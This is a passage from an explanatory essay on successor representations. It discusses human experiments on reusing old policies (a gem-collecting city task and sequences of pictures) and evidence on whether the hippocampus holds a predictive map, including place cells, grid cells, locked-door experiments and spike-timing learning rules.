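| (1, −1, 1) | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

A planner who knows all the numbers would now always choose City 2 or City 3. An agent that has stored only its two successful policies would choose City 1 or City 4, whichever pays more at the new prices. A model-free agent would also choose City 1 or City 4, but it couldn't tell which one now pays more.

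People chose City 1 or City 4 on 68.81% of the test trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. On those trials, they chose the better of the two 92.86% of the time. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial. They would have earned about 77 by choosing at random, 165 by always choosing the better of City 1 and City 4, and 180 by always choosing the best of all four cities.

People picked between the old cities according to the new prices, so their choices don't suggest that they were still pursuing an old goal. They chose like the collecting robot at the fork, which had the right weights but considered only the tracks it had already learned. This prediction depends on which policies someone stores. If a participant had stored a policy for each of the four cities, the same rule would always have led to the best city. Hall-McMaster and colleagues assumed that people store only the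 policies that were best in training.

### Why did people stay with the old cities?

On every new task in this game, reusing the better old city earned people only 10 or 20 points less than choosing the best city, so they would have gained very little by comparing all four. Hall-McMaster and colleagues list this as a limitation. They think people might have compared the four cities more evenly if the neglected ones had offered more, and they recommend varying the difference in points in future experiments.

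People also had little experience of City 2 and City 3. They chose each on about 6.5% of training trials, or roughly 3 of the 48 in a round, compared with 20 or more for each of the other two. The experimenters shuffled the numbers before the next round, so participants had to learn the cities again. A participant could have intended to compare all four cities but not remembered two of them.

To check this, Hall-McMaster and colleagues asked the participants after the scan how many gems each city had held in the last round. The estimates were not reliably worse for the neglected cities, but participants who remembered those cities less accurately tended to reuse the old policies more (a correlation of 0.49). Hall-McMaster and colleagues therefore concede that people may have planned with incomplete or unreliable knowledge, so the experiment is evidence only against planning with perfect knowledge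 of all four cities.

The payoffs suggest a further possibility. The third gem had a price of 0 in every training task, so the participants had no reason to remember how many of them a city held. On the new tasks its price was 1 or −1. Suppose a participant remembers the first two gems in all four cities but leaves the third out of the calculation:

| New prices | Best city | Best city without gem 3 | What people chose most |
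|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | City 3 | City 1 | City 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | City 2 | City 4 | City 4 |
| (1, −1, 1) | City 2 | City 1 | City 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | City 3 | City 3 | City 3 and City 4 about equally |

This participant would seem to reuse old policies on the first three tasks, even without favouring the old cities. On the last task, City 3 would score slightly higher than City 4, with 290 points against 260. People chose City 3 in 42% of those trials and City 4 in 40%, whereas policy reuse predicts that they would choose City 4.

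If this is what happened, people had the right goal but had lost a feature that never affected their earlier rewards. The estimates from after the scan could help test this, since they should be worse for the third gem than for the other two. An artificial agent that learns its features from rewards can lose distinctions in the same way.

Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that some people may respond to similar prices with similar choices, which could also explain the even split on the last task. They note that Tomov and colleagues had seen signs of this in a minority of participants. Looking only at the most valuable gem would also match policy reuse on three of the four tasks.

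The experiment was also limited to one decision per trial, so the successor features of a choice were just the gems in that city. It therefore tested whether people reuse policies, but not whether they predict features over several steps.

### Old solutions in the brain

The scans provide some support for policy reuse. Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize from brain activity which city a participant was seeing on the results screen, then applied it to the new tasks. Chance-level evidence for any one city was 25%. Evidence for the better old city averaged 28.1% in the occipitotemporal cortex, a largely visual region, and 25.9% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with choosing actions by context. In both regions, evidence for the better old city was stronger than evidence for the city that actually paid most.

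These effects are small but statistically significant. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual region reused the better old city more often. On the task where people were evenly split, this region had a detectable signal for City 4 but not for City 3, which fits policy reuse better than the alternatives. The prefrontal signal is harder to interpret because it was no longer detectable when Hall-McMaster and colleagues left out the trials in which the participant chose the city in question. It may therefore reflect the choice itself rather than a comparison of candidates.

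Another prediction failed. If people compute the value of an old policy from its features, Hall-McMaster and colleagues expected to detect the numbers of gems in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and in the orbitofrontal cortex. They detected the numbers in neither region, nor in the two regions where they had detected the cities. The brain may still have represented the gems. They had trained the classifier for numbers on a separate memory task, and in the medial temporal lobe it couldn't recognize the numbers even in that task.

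### New pictures in a familiar order

In the gem game, the features kept their meaning when the prices changed, but people also carry knowledge over to situations where everything they see is new. Luettgau, Erdmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization*, showed 238 people sequences of scenes. Each scene combined two pictures, such as a boy and a ball, and each picture changed according to its own pattern.

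For one group, the first picture went round a cycle of four, while the second moved randomly back and forth along a line of six. For the other group, the first picture moved along a line of four, while the second went round a cycle of six. Both groups then saw the same sequence of entirely new pictures, in which a cycle of four and a cycle of six ran at once. Each group had therefore already seen one of the two cycles, but with different pictures.

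After each sequence, participants saw a scene and chose the next one from two options. The wrong option differed from the right one in only one picture, so each question tested one of the patterns. Some questions used pairs of pictures that had never appeared together. In the second phase, participants correctly answered 76% of questions about familiar scenes and 66% of questions about new pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have learned something about the separate pictures.

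People who had already seen the cycle of four did better on questions about the new cycle of four, and people who had already seen the cycle of six did better on the new cycle of six, though their advantage was smaller. The advantage appeared in the first few trials, and a second sample of 137 people gave similar results. Practice alone would not explain this pattern, because it would have helped both groups equally with both cycles.

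Luettgau and colleagues compared three models. The first learned a successor representation of whole scenes, so it couldn't make predictions about new pairs of pictures. The second learned successor features for the separate pictures, so it could handle new pairs. But the second phase used new pictures, which had new features, so the model had to learn from scratch and couldn't reproduce the difference between the groups.

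The third model also matched new pictures to old ones. In a cycle of four with γ = 0.5, the discounted visits to the next four pictures are about 1.07, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13, whatever the pictures show. The model searched for the matching that made the old and new tables of predictions most alike, then combined the matched old predictions with the new ones. Versions of this model fit 94.2% of participants best, and only this model reproduced the difference between the groups.

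Ordinary successor features therefore can't explain how people reused the cycles, but an extended version can. All three candidates were successor models, so the comparison doesn't show that people use a successor representation. The matching was also simpler than it usually is outside the laboratory, because there were as many new pictures as old ones.

The participants only had to predict the next scene, so the experiment did not test whether they could transfer a goal. Matching the new pictures to the old ones by pattern would not be enough for that kind of transfer. A cycle of four looks the same from each position, so there are four equally good ways to match the pictures, and all four give the same predictions. But if one of the old pictures had earned a reward, each matching would assign that reward to a different new picture, and at most one of them could be the picture the experimenter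 intended.

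## Does the hippocampus hold a predictive map?

Researchers fitted the successor models in those experiments to people's choices, but a planning model sometimes fitted almost as well. They can also test the idea with brain recordings, because a successor representation implies when particular cells should fire.

The main candidate for a predictive map in the brain is the hippocampus, a deep region that people and other mammals need for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. By recording enough of these cells, a researcher can work out where a rat is. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal lattice. In the traditional view, place cells and grid cells provide a map of space, and place cells mark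 where the animal is now.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells represent where the animal is going. They hypothesised that each place cell stands for one location and fires at a rate proportional to the discounted number of visits the animal can expect to make there. The cell fires slowly when the animal is at a distance, faster as it gets closer, and not at all when the animal's usual behaviour no longer leads there.

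For the corridor with three rooms and γ = 0.5, the relative firing rates would be as follows. (The hypothesis also counts the present visit, so the numbers differ from those in the first table of the corridor.)

| Agent's position | Cell for A | Cell for B | Cell for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each row shows how all the cells fire at one moment, and each column shows one cell's place field. The cell for B starts firing while the agent is still in A and stops when the agent leaves B.

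### Direction, barriers, rewards and grids

This hypothesis is hard to tell from simpler ones when an animal wanders at random in an open room. A cell whose firing depended only on the animal's distance from one location would also have a round field that fades towards the edge. The predictions differ when something makes the animal's movements less random.

If a rat always runs the same way along a track, its place fields should stretch against the direction of travel, as the field for B stretches into A. Distance alone can't explain this skew, because the distance between two places is the same in both directions. Earlier recordings had shown this skew.

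Place fields should also stop at walls, and a new barrier should change fields near the blocked route more than distant ones. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this pattern from recordings of rats that had to detour in a maze.

The predictive-map hypothesis implies that a reward should affect place fields only indirectly, by changing where the animal goes and how long it stays. In one experiment, rats swam round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform had the most field centres, and the segment just before it had the second most. The hypothesis can explain both findings, but it also implies that fields near the platform are larger, and the fields there were about the same size as elsewhere.

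In this theory, grid cells hold a compressed version of the table. Stachenfeld and colleagues compare them to the table's eigenvectors, patterns that add up, in the right amounts, to the whole table. These patterns are closely related to the Laplacian features that some artificial agents learn. They depend on where the animal can go, so they should change with the shape of the room. Both the eigenvectors and the grids recorded in animals lined up with the walls of a square enclosure, varied in orientation in a round one, and differed between the two halves of a trapezoid. In a rectangular room, however, the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, while real grids have roughly the same spacing in every direction. Work by another group suggests that requiring firing rates to be non-negative would remove this mismatch.

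Most of this work fits a single idea to results that other researchers had already published. It shows that the idea can account for many findings, but a stricter test requires an experiment designed to distinguish it from competing explanations.

### Dots that people expected to see

Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, ran such an experiment with 35 people in a brain scanner. The participants watched four dots flash in rapid succession, always in the same places and in the order A, B, C, D. After 512 repetitions, they occasionally saw only one of the dots.

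Each dot activates its own small patch of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, so the scanner can show whether a patch responds when nothing appears in its part of the visual field. When a single dot flashed, the patches for dots that usually followed it were more active than those for dots that usually came before it. Activity was much weaker for dots further ahead in the sequence. The fitted discount factor was 0.14, so each further step cut the expected activity to about a seventh.

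A successor model fitted the data better than a model in which any dot evokes all the others equally. The advantage was modest, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time.

The hippocampus has no such patches, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize eight possible dot positions from the overall pattern of activity there. It was right 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signal was weak, but on trials with a single dot it favoured later dots over earlier ones. This effect was absent in V2, the next visual area, so it doesn't reflect a general response across the brain.

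The experiment shows that the brain predicts forward along the sequence, but a successor representation isn't the only possible explanation. If the brain had stored only that C follows B and D follows C, a flash at B could trigger a prediction of C, which could then trigger one of D. The scanner measures responses over several seconds, which is far too slow to distinguish this chain from a stored prediction of both dots. The participants also couldn't influence the order of the dots, so the experiment couldn't show whether the predictions depend on a policy.

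### Four rooms with lockable doors

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from an experiment that changed the available routes but not the space itself. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, recorded from five rats in four identical boxes arranged in a square and connected by doors that a rat could push open. The locks were at the top of the doors, out of sight unless the rat reared up, so a locked door looked and felt like any other until the rat tried it. In the earlier detour experiment, the new barrier had also changed the shape of the maze and the way the rats moved, and either change could have altered the place fields.

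Each recording day had five sessions. All the doors were open in the first two sessions and the last. In the third and fourth, the experimenters either locked one door in both directions or made all four doors one-way. In every session, they rang a bell at one box, threw in food while the rat foraged there, and then rang the bell at another box.

The rats quickly learned which doors were locked. Within the first quarter of a session, they were pushing those doors less than the others, and they still did so after the experimenters unlocked them.

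Their place fields didn't change. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells on the days with one locked door and 161 on the days with one-way doors. Firing maps from before and after the change were no less similar than maps from two sessions with every door open, both across the whole maze and within 25 cm of the doors. With one door locked, only 13 cells changed in a way that might reflect the lock, no more than changed between the two open sessions. The number, size and firing rates of the fields also stayed the same.

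In the corridor example, locking the door between B and C would silence the cell for C in both A and B. Researchers recorded from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and found no such effect.

### Could the predictions be somewhere else?

A defender of the hypothesis could say it implies only a small change in this experiment. Duvelle and colleagues based most of their comparisons on periods when the rat foraged inside one box, so that changes in its route wouldn't distort the results. But a foraging rat rarely goes through a door. Suppose it does so on one in ten visits to a doorway. The cell for a spot just behind the door would then fire at roughly a tenth of its full rate when the rat is in front of it, and locking the door could remove only that tenth. This is a fair objection to the main comparisons, but two further analyses included the rats' trips between boxes. One measured how far fields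 extended through doorways, and the other decoded the rat's position from its place cells. Neither showed an effect of the locks.

Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the predicted effects might appear when animals repeat the same routes. The backward shift on tracks does seem robust. *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* (2025) reports it for CA1 in both familiar and new surroundings, while fields in the retrosplenial cortex, another region involved in navigation, shifted less or not at all. But if place fields contain predictions only about habitual routes, they can't explain how the rats came to avoid a locked door within minutes.

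The predictions might instead be in the subiculum, which receives the output of CA1. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025) calculated successor features from simulated place cells and the real paths of rats and mice. They compared these features with recordings from animals in square boxes. The table shows the average correlation between the model and the recordings.

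| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features, real paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Successor features, random paths | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Place cells without predictions | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In the subiculum, the successor features fitted the firing best, and they fitted better with real paths than with random ones. Habits such as running along the walls therefore seem to shape the firing there, as expected if the firing depends on a policy. In CA1, the models' fits did not differ significantly.

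The best discount factor also differed, corresponding to a horizon of 16 to 20 seconds in the subiculum and only 1 to 2 seconds in CA1. With such a short horizon, a successor feature looks much like the place field it comes from, so CA1 may still contain short-range predictions that this comparison would miss. The recordings came from boxes without lockable doors, so they couldn't be used to test whether subiculum cells respond to a change of route. Repeating the four-room experiment with electrodes in the subiculum would test this.

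Knowledge of the doors might also appear in replay, in which place cells fire in rapid sequence during rest, as if the animal were running a route. According to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, Widloski and Foster observed that replayed routes follow a maze's layout and adapt when it changes. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) analyses recordings from a four-room maze with locking doors, apparently the same experiment, and reports that new place fields emerged after replay at a recently locked door. A comparison of average firing maps could easily miss a few such fields.

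Hippocampal replay may therefore help with learning about blocked routes, but not necessarily through a successor representation. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023), simulated replay adapts to new barriers using a representation that doesn't depend on the current policy.

### How neurons could learn the table

An artificial agent can learn its table from prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what happens at the next step. Nobody knows of a mechanism in the hippocampus that would compute such errors for places. Hippocampal synapses follow a simpler rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it if the order is reversed. The two spikes must occur within about 20 to 50 milliseconds of each other, but a rat can take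 seconds to run from one place to another.

George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, simulated a way to bridge this gap. Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about 8 to 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. In each cycle, place cells fire in the order of the places they represent, from just behind the animal to just ahead. The cells for a whole stretch of track therefore fire within about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for the plasticity rule to work.

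After 30 simulated minutes on a circular track, the connection strengths accounted for 87% of the variance in a successor table produced by an ordinary learning algorithm. Without the compressed sequences, they accounted for 63%, and learning took more than four times as long. Some connections switched from exciting the next cell to inhibiting it, which George and colleagues acknowledge is biologically implausible.

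*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) proves that a similar network follows a known learning algorithm. When the animal spends a long time in each place, the network learns one step at a time. On a track with four places, it first learns to predict the fourth place from the third, then from the second, and then from the first. During fast replay, it learns from whole sequences, much like an agent that counts which places came later in each recording. In the simulations, combining the two kinds of learning made early learning faster and the final table more accurate. The discount factor, which sets how much later visits count, also depended on how long the animal stayed in a place and how fast neurons fired there.

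An animal with such a table can overlook a reward off its usual routes, just as the agent missed the food in the side passage. If a rat has only ever run along a track from left to right, then at the middle of the track it will assign no value to food that appears at the left end.

Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, studied a learning rule that ignores which of two cells fired first. Some synapses in CA3, the region that feeds into CA1, appear to work this way. They proved that the rule learns the table of an animal that is equally likely to travel forwards or backwards along its usual routes. In this table, the food gives every place on the track some value, and the value increases towards the left end, so the rat would turn round.

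In simulated grids, agents had to reach new targets using the table they had learned for an old one. Agents with the symmetric rule took fewer steps than agents with the ordinary rule. When Keck and colleagues made some connections one-way, the ordinary rule did better, because the symmetric table predicted return journeys that were impossible.

The symmetric rule would also explain why place fields shift less in CA3 than in CA1. It may fit another finding by Ekman and colleagues, who saw that hippocampal traces of neighbouring dots faded towards both the past and the future. But CA3 fields shift in unfamiliar surroundings, so the rule can't always be equally symmetric.

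The networks of George and colleagues and Bono and colleagues start with ready-made place fields. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, derive the fields from simulated entorhinal cells, including cells that fire near objects and cells that fire just before or after a reward. Place fields in the model then cluster around objects and rewards, as they do in real animals. Around objects, the clustering already appears in the layer below the one that learns predictions. The cluster of fields near the hidden platform is therefore weaker evidence for a predictive map than it first seemed, because signals about the reward might have produced it directly. Still, without the predictive layer, the simulated agent learned to find its goal more slowly and moved with little direction when it was far from the reward.

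### From the map to the goal

A predictive map in the brain would help explain how animals adjust quickly to new rewards. An animal learns to fear a box sooner, for example, if it has explored the box for several minutes before the first shock. In a simulation by Stachenfeld and colleagues, exploration builds the map, and what the animal learns from the shock then spreads rapidly to the places that lead to where it happened.

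The table contains no goal. Russek and colleagues consider the prefrontal cortex one possible site for it and the hippocampus another. They suggest that if the table is in the hippocampus, its connections to the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning values, would hold the reward weights. Even a complete recording of a rat's place cells would then resemble an agent's ψ without its w, and a researcher couldn't tell from it what the rat wants.

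However, the brain may not fully separate facts from goals. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) moved a hidden reward while mice ran through virtual environments. The firing fields of some CA1 cells moved with the reward, keeping the same position relative to it.

Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues, in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, followed CA1 cells in seven mice for weeks as the mice learned a touchscreen task. Of 225 cells that responded to the reward, 47 (21%, compared with 5% expected by chance) gradually shifted their firing towards earlier events, such as the run to the reward or the choice on the screen. A model that learns from errors in predicting reward reproduced the shift. The result supports the idea that the hippocampus makes predictions, but these are at least partly about reward. In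 a pure successor representation, reward has an effect only by changing behaviour. If earlier rewards help to shape the map, they could also influence how an animal pursues a new goal.

The map may not explain everything an animal does well. The rats in the four rooms adapted to the locked doors even though their average firing maps in CA1 stayed the same, so they may have relied on replay or on another part of the brain. An artificial agent that has only successor features might lack whatever made the rats flexible.

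The same rats also show how little we can learn about an animal's goal from an accurate map. The experimenters used the bell to indicate which box would have food, although they hadn't specifically trained the rats to connect the two. The rats ran faster after the bell, and their place cells gave a good indication of which quarter of which box they were in. But when the bell rang in a box that wasn't next door, they often stopped to forage in other boxes on the way. They may have learned to look for food in every box, or they may have understood the bell and found that they lost little by stopping. Their place cells could look the same in both cases. An experimenter could test this by removing the food if the rat took too long to arrive, and seeing whether it still stopped on the way.
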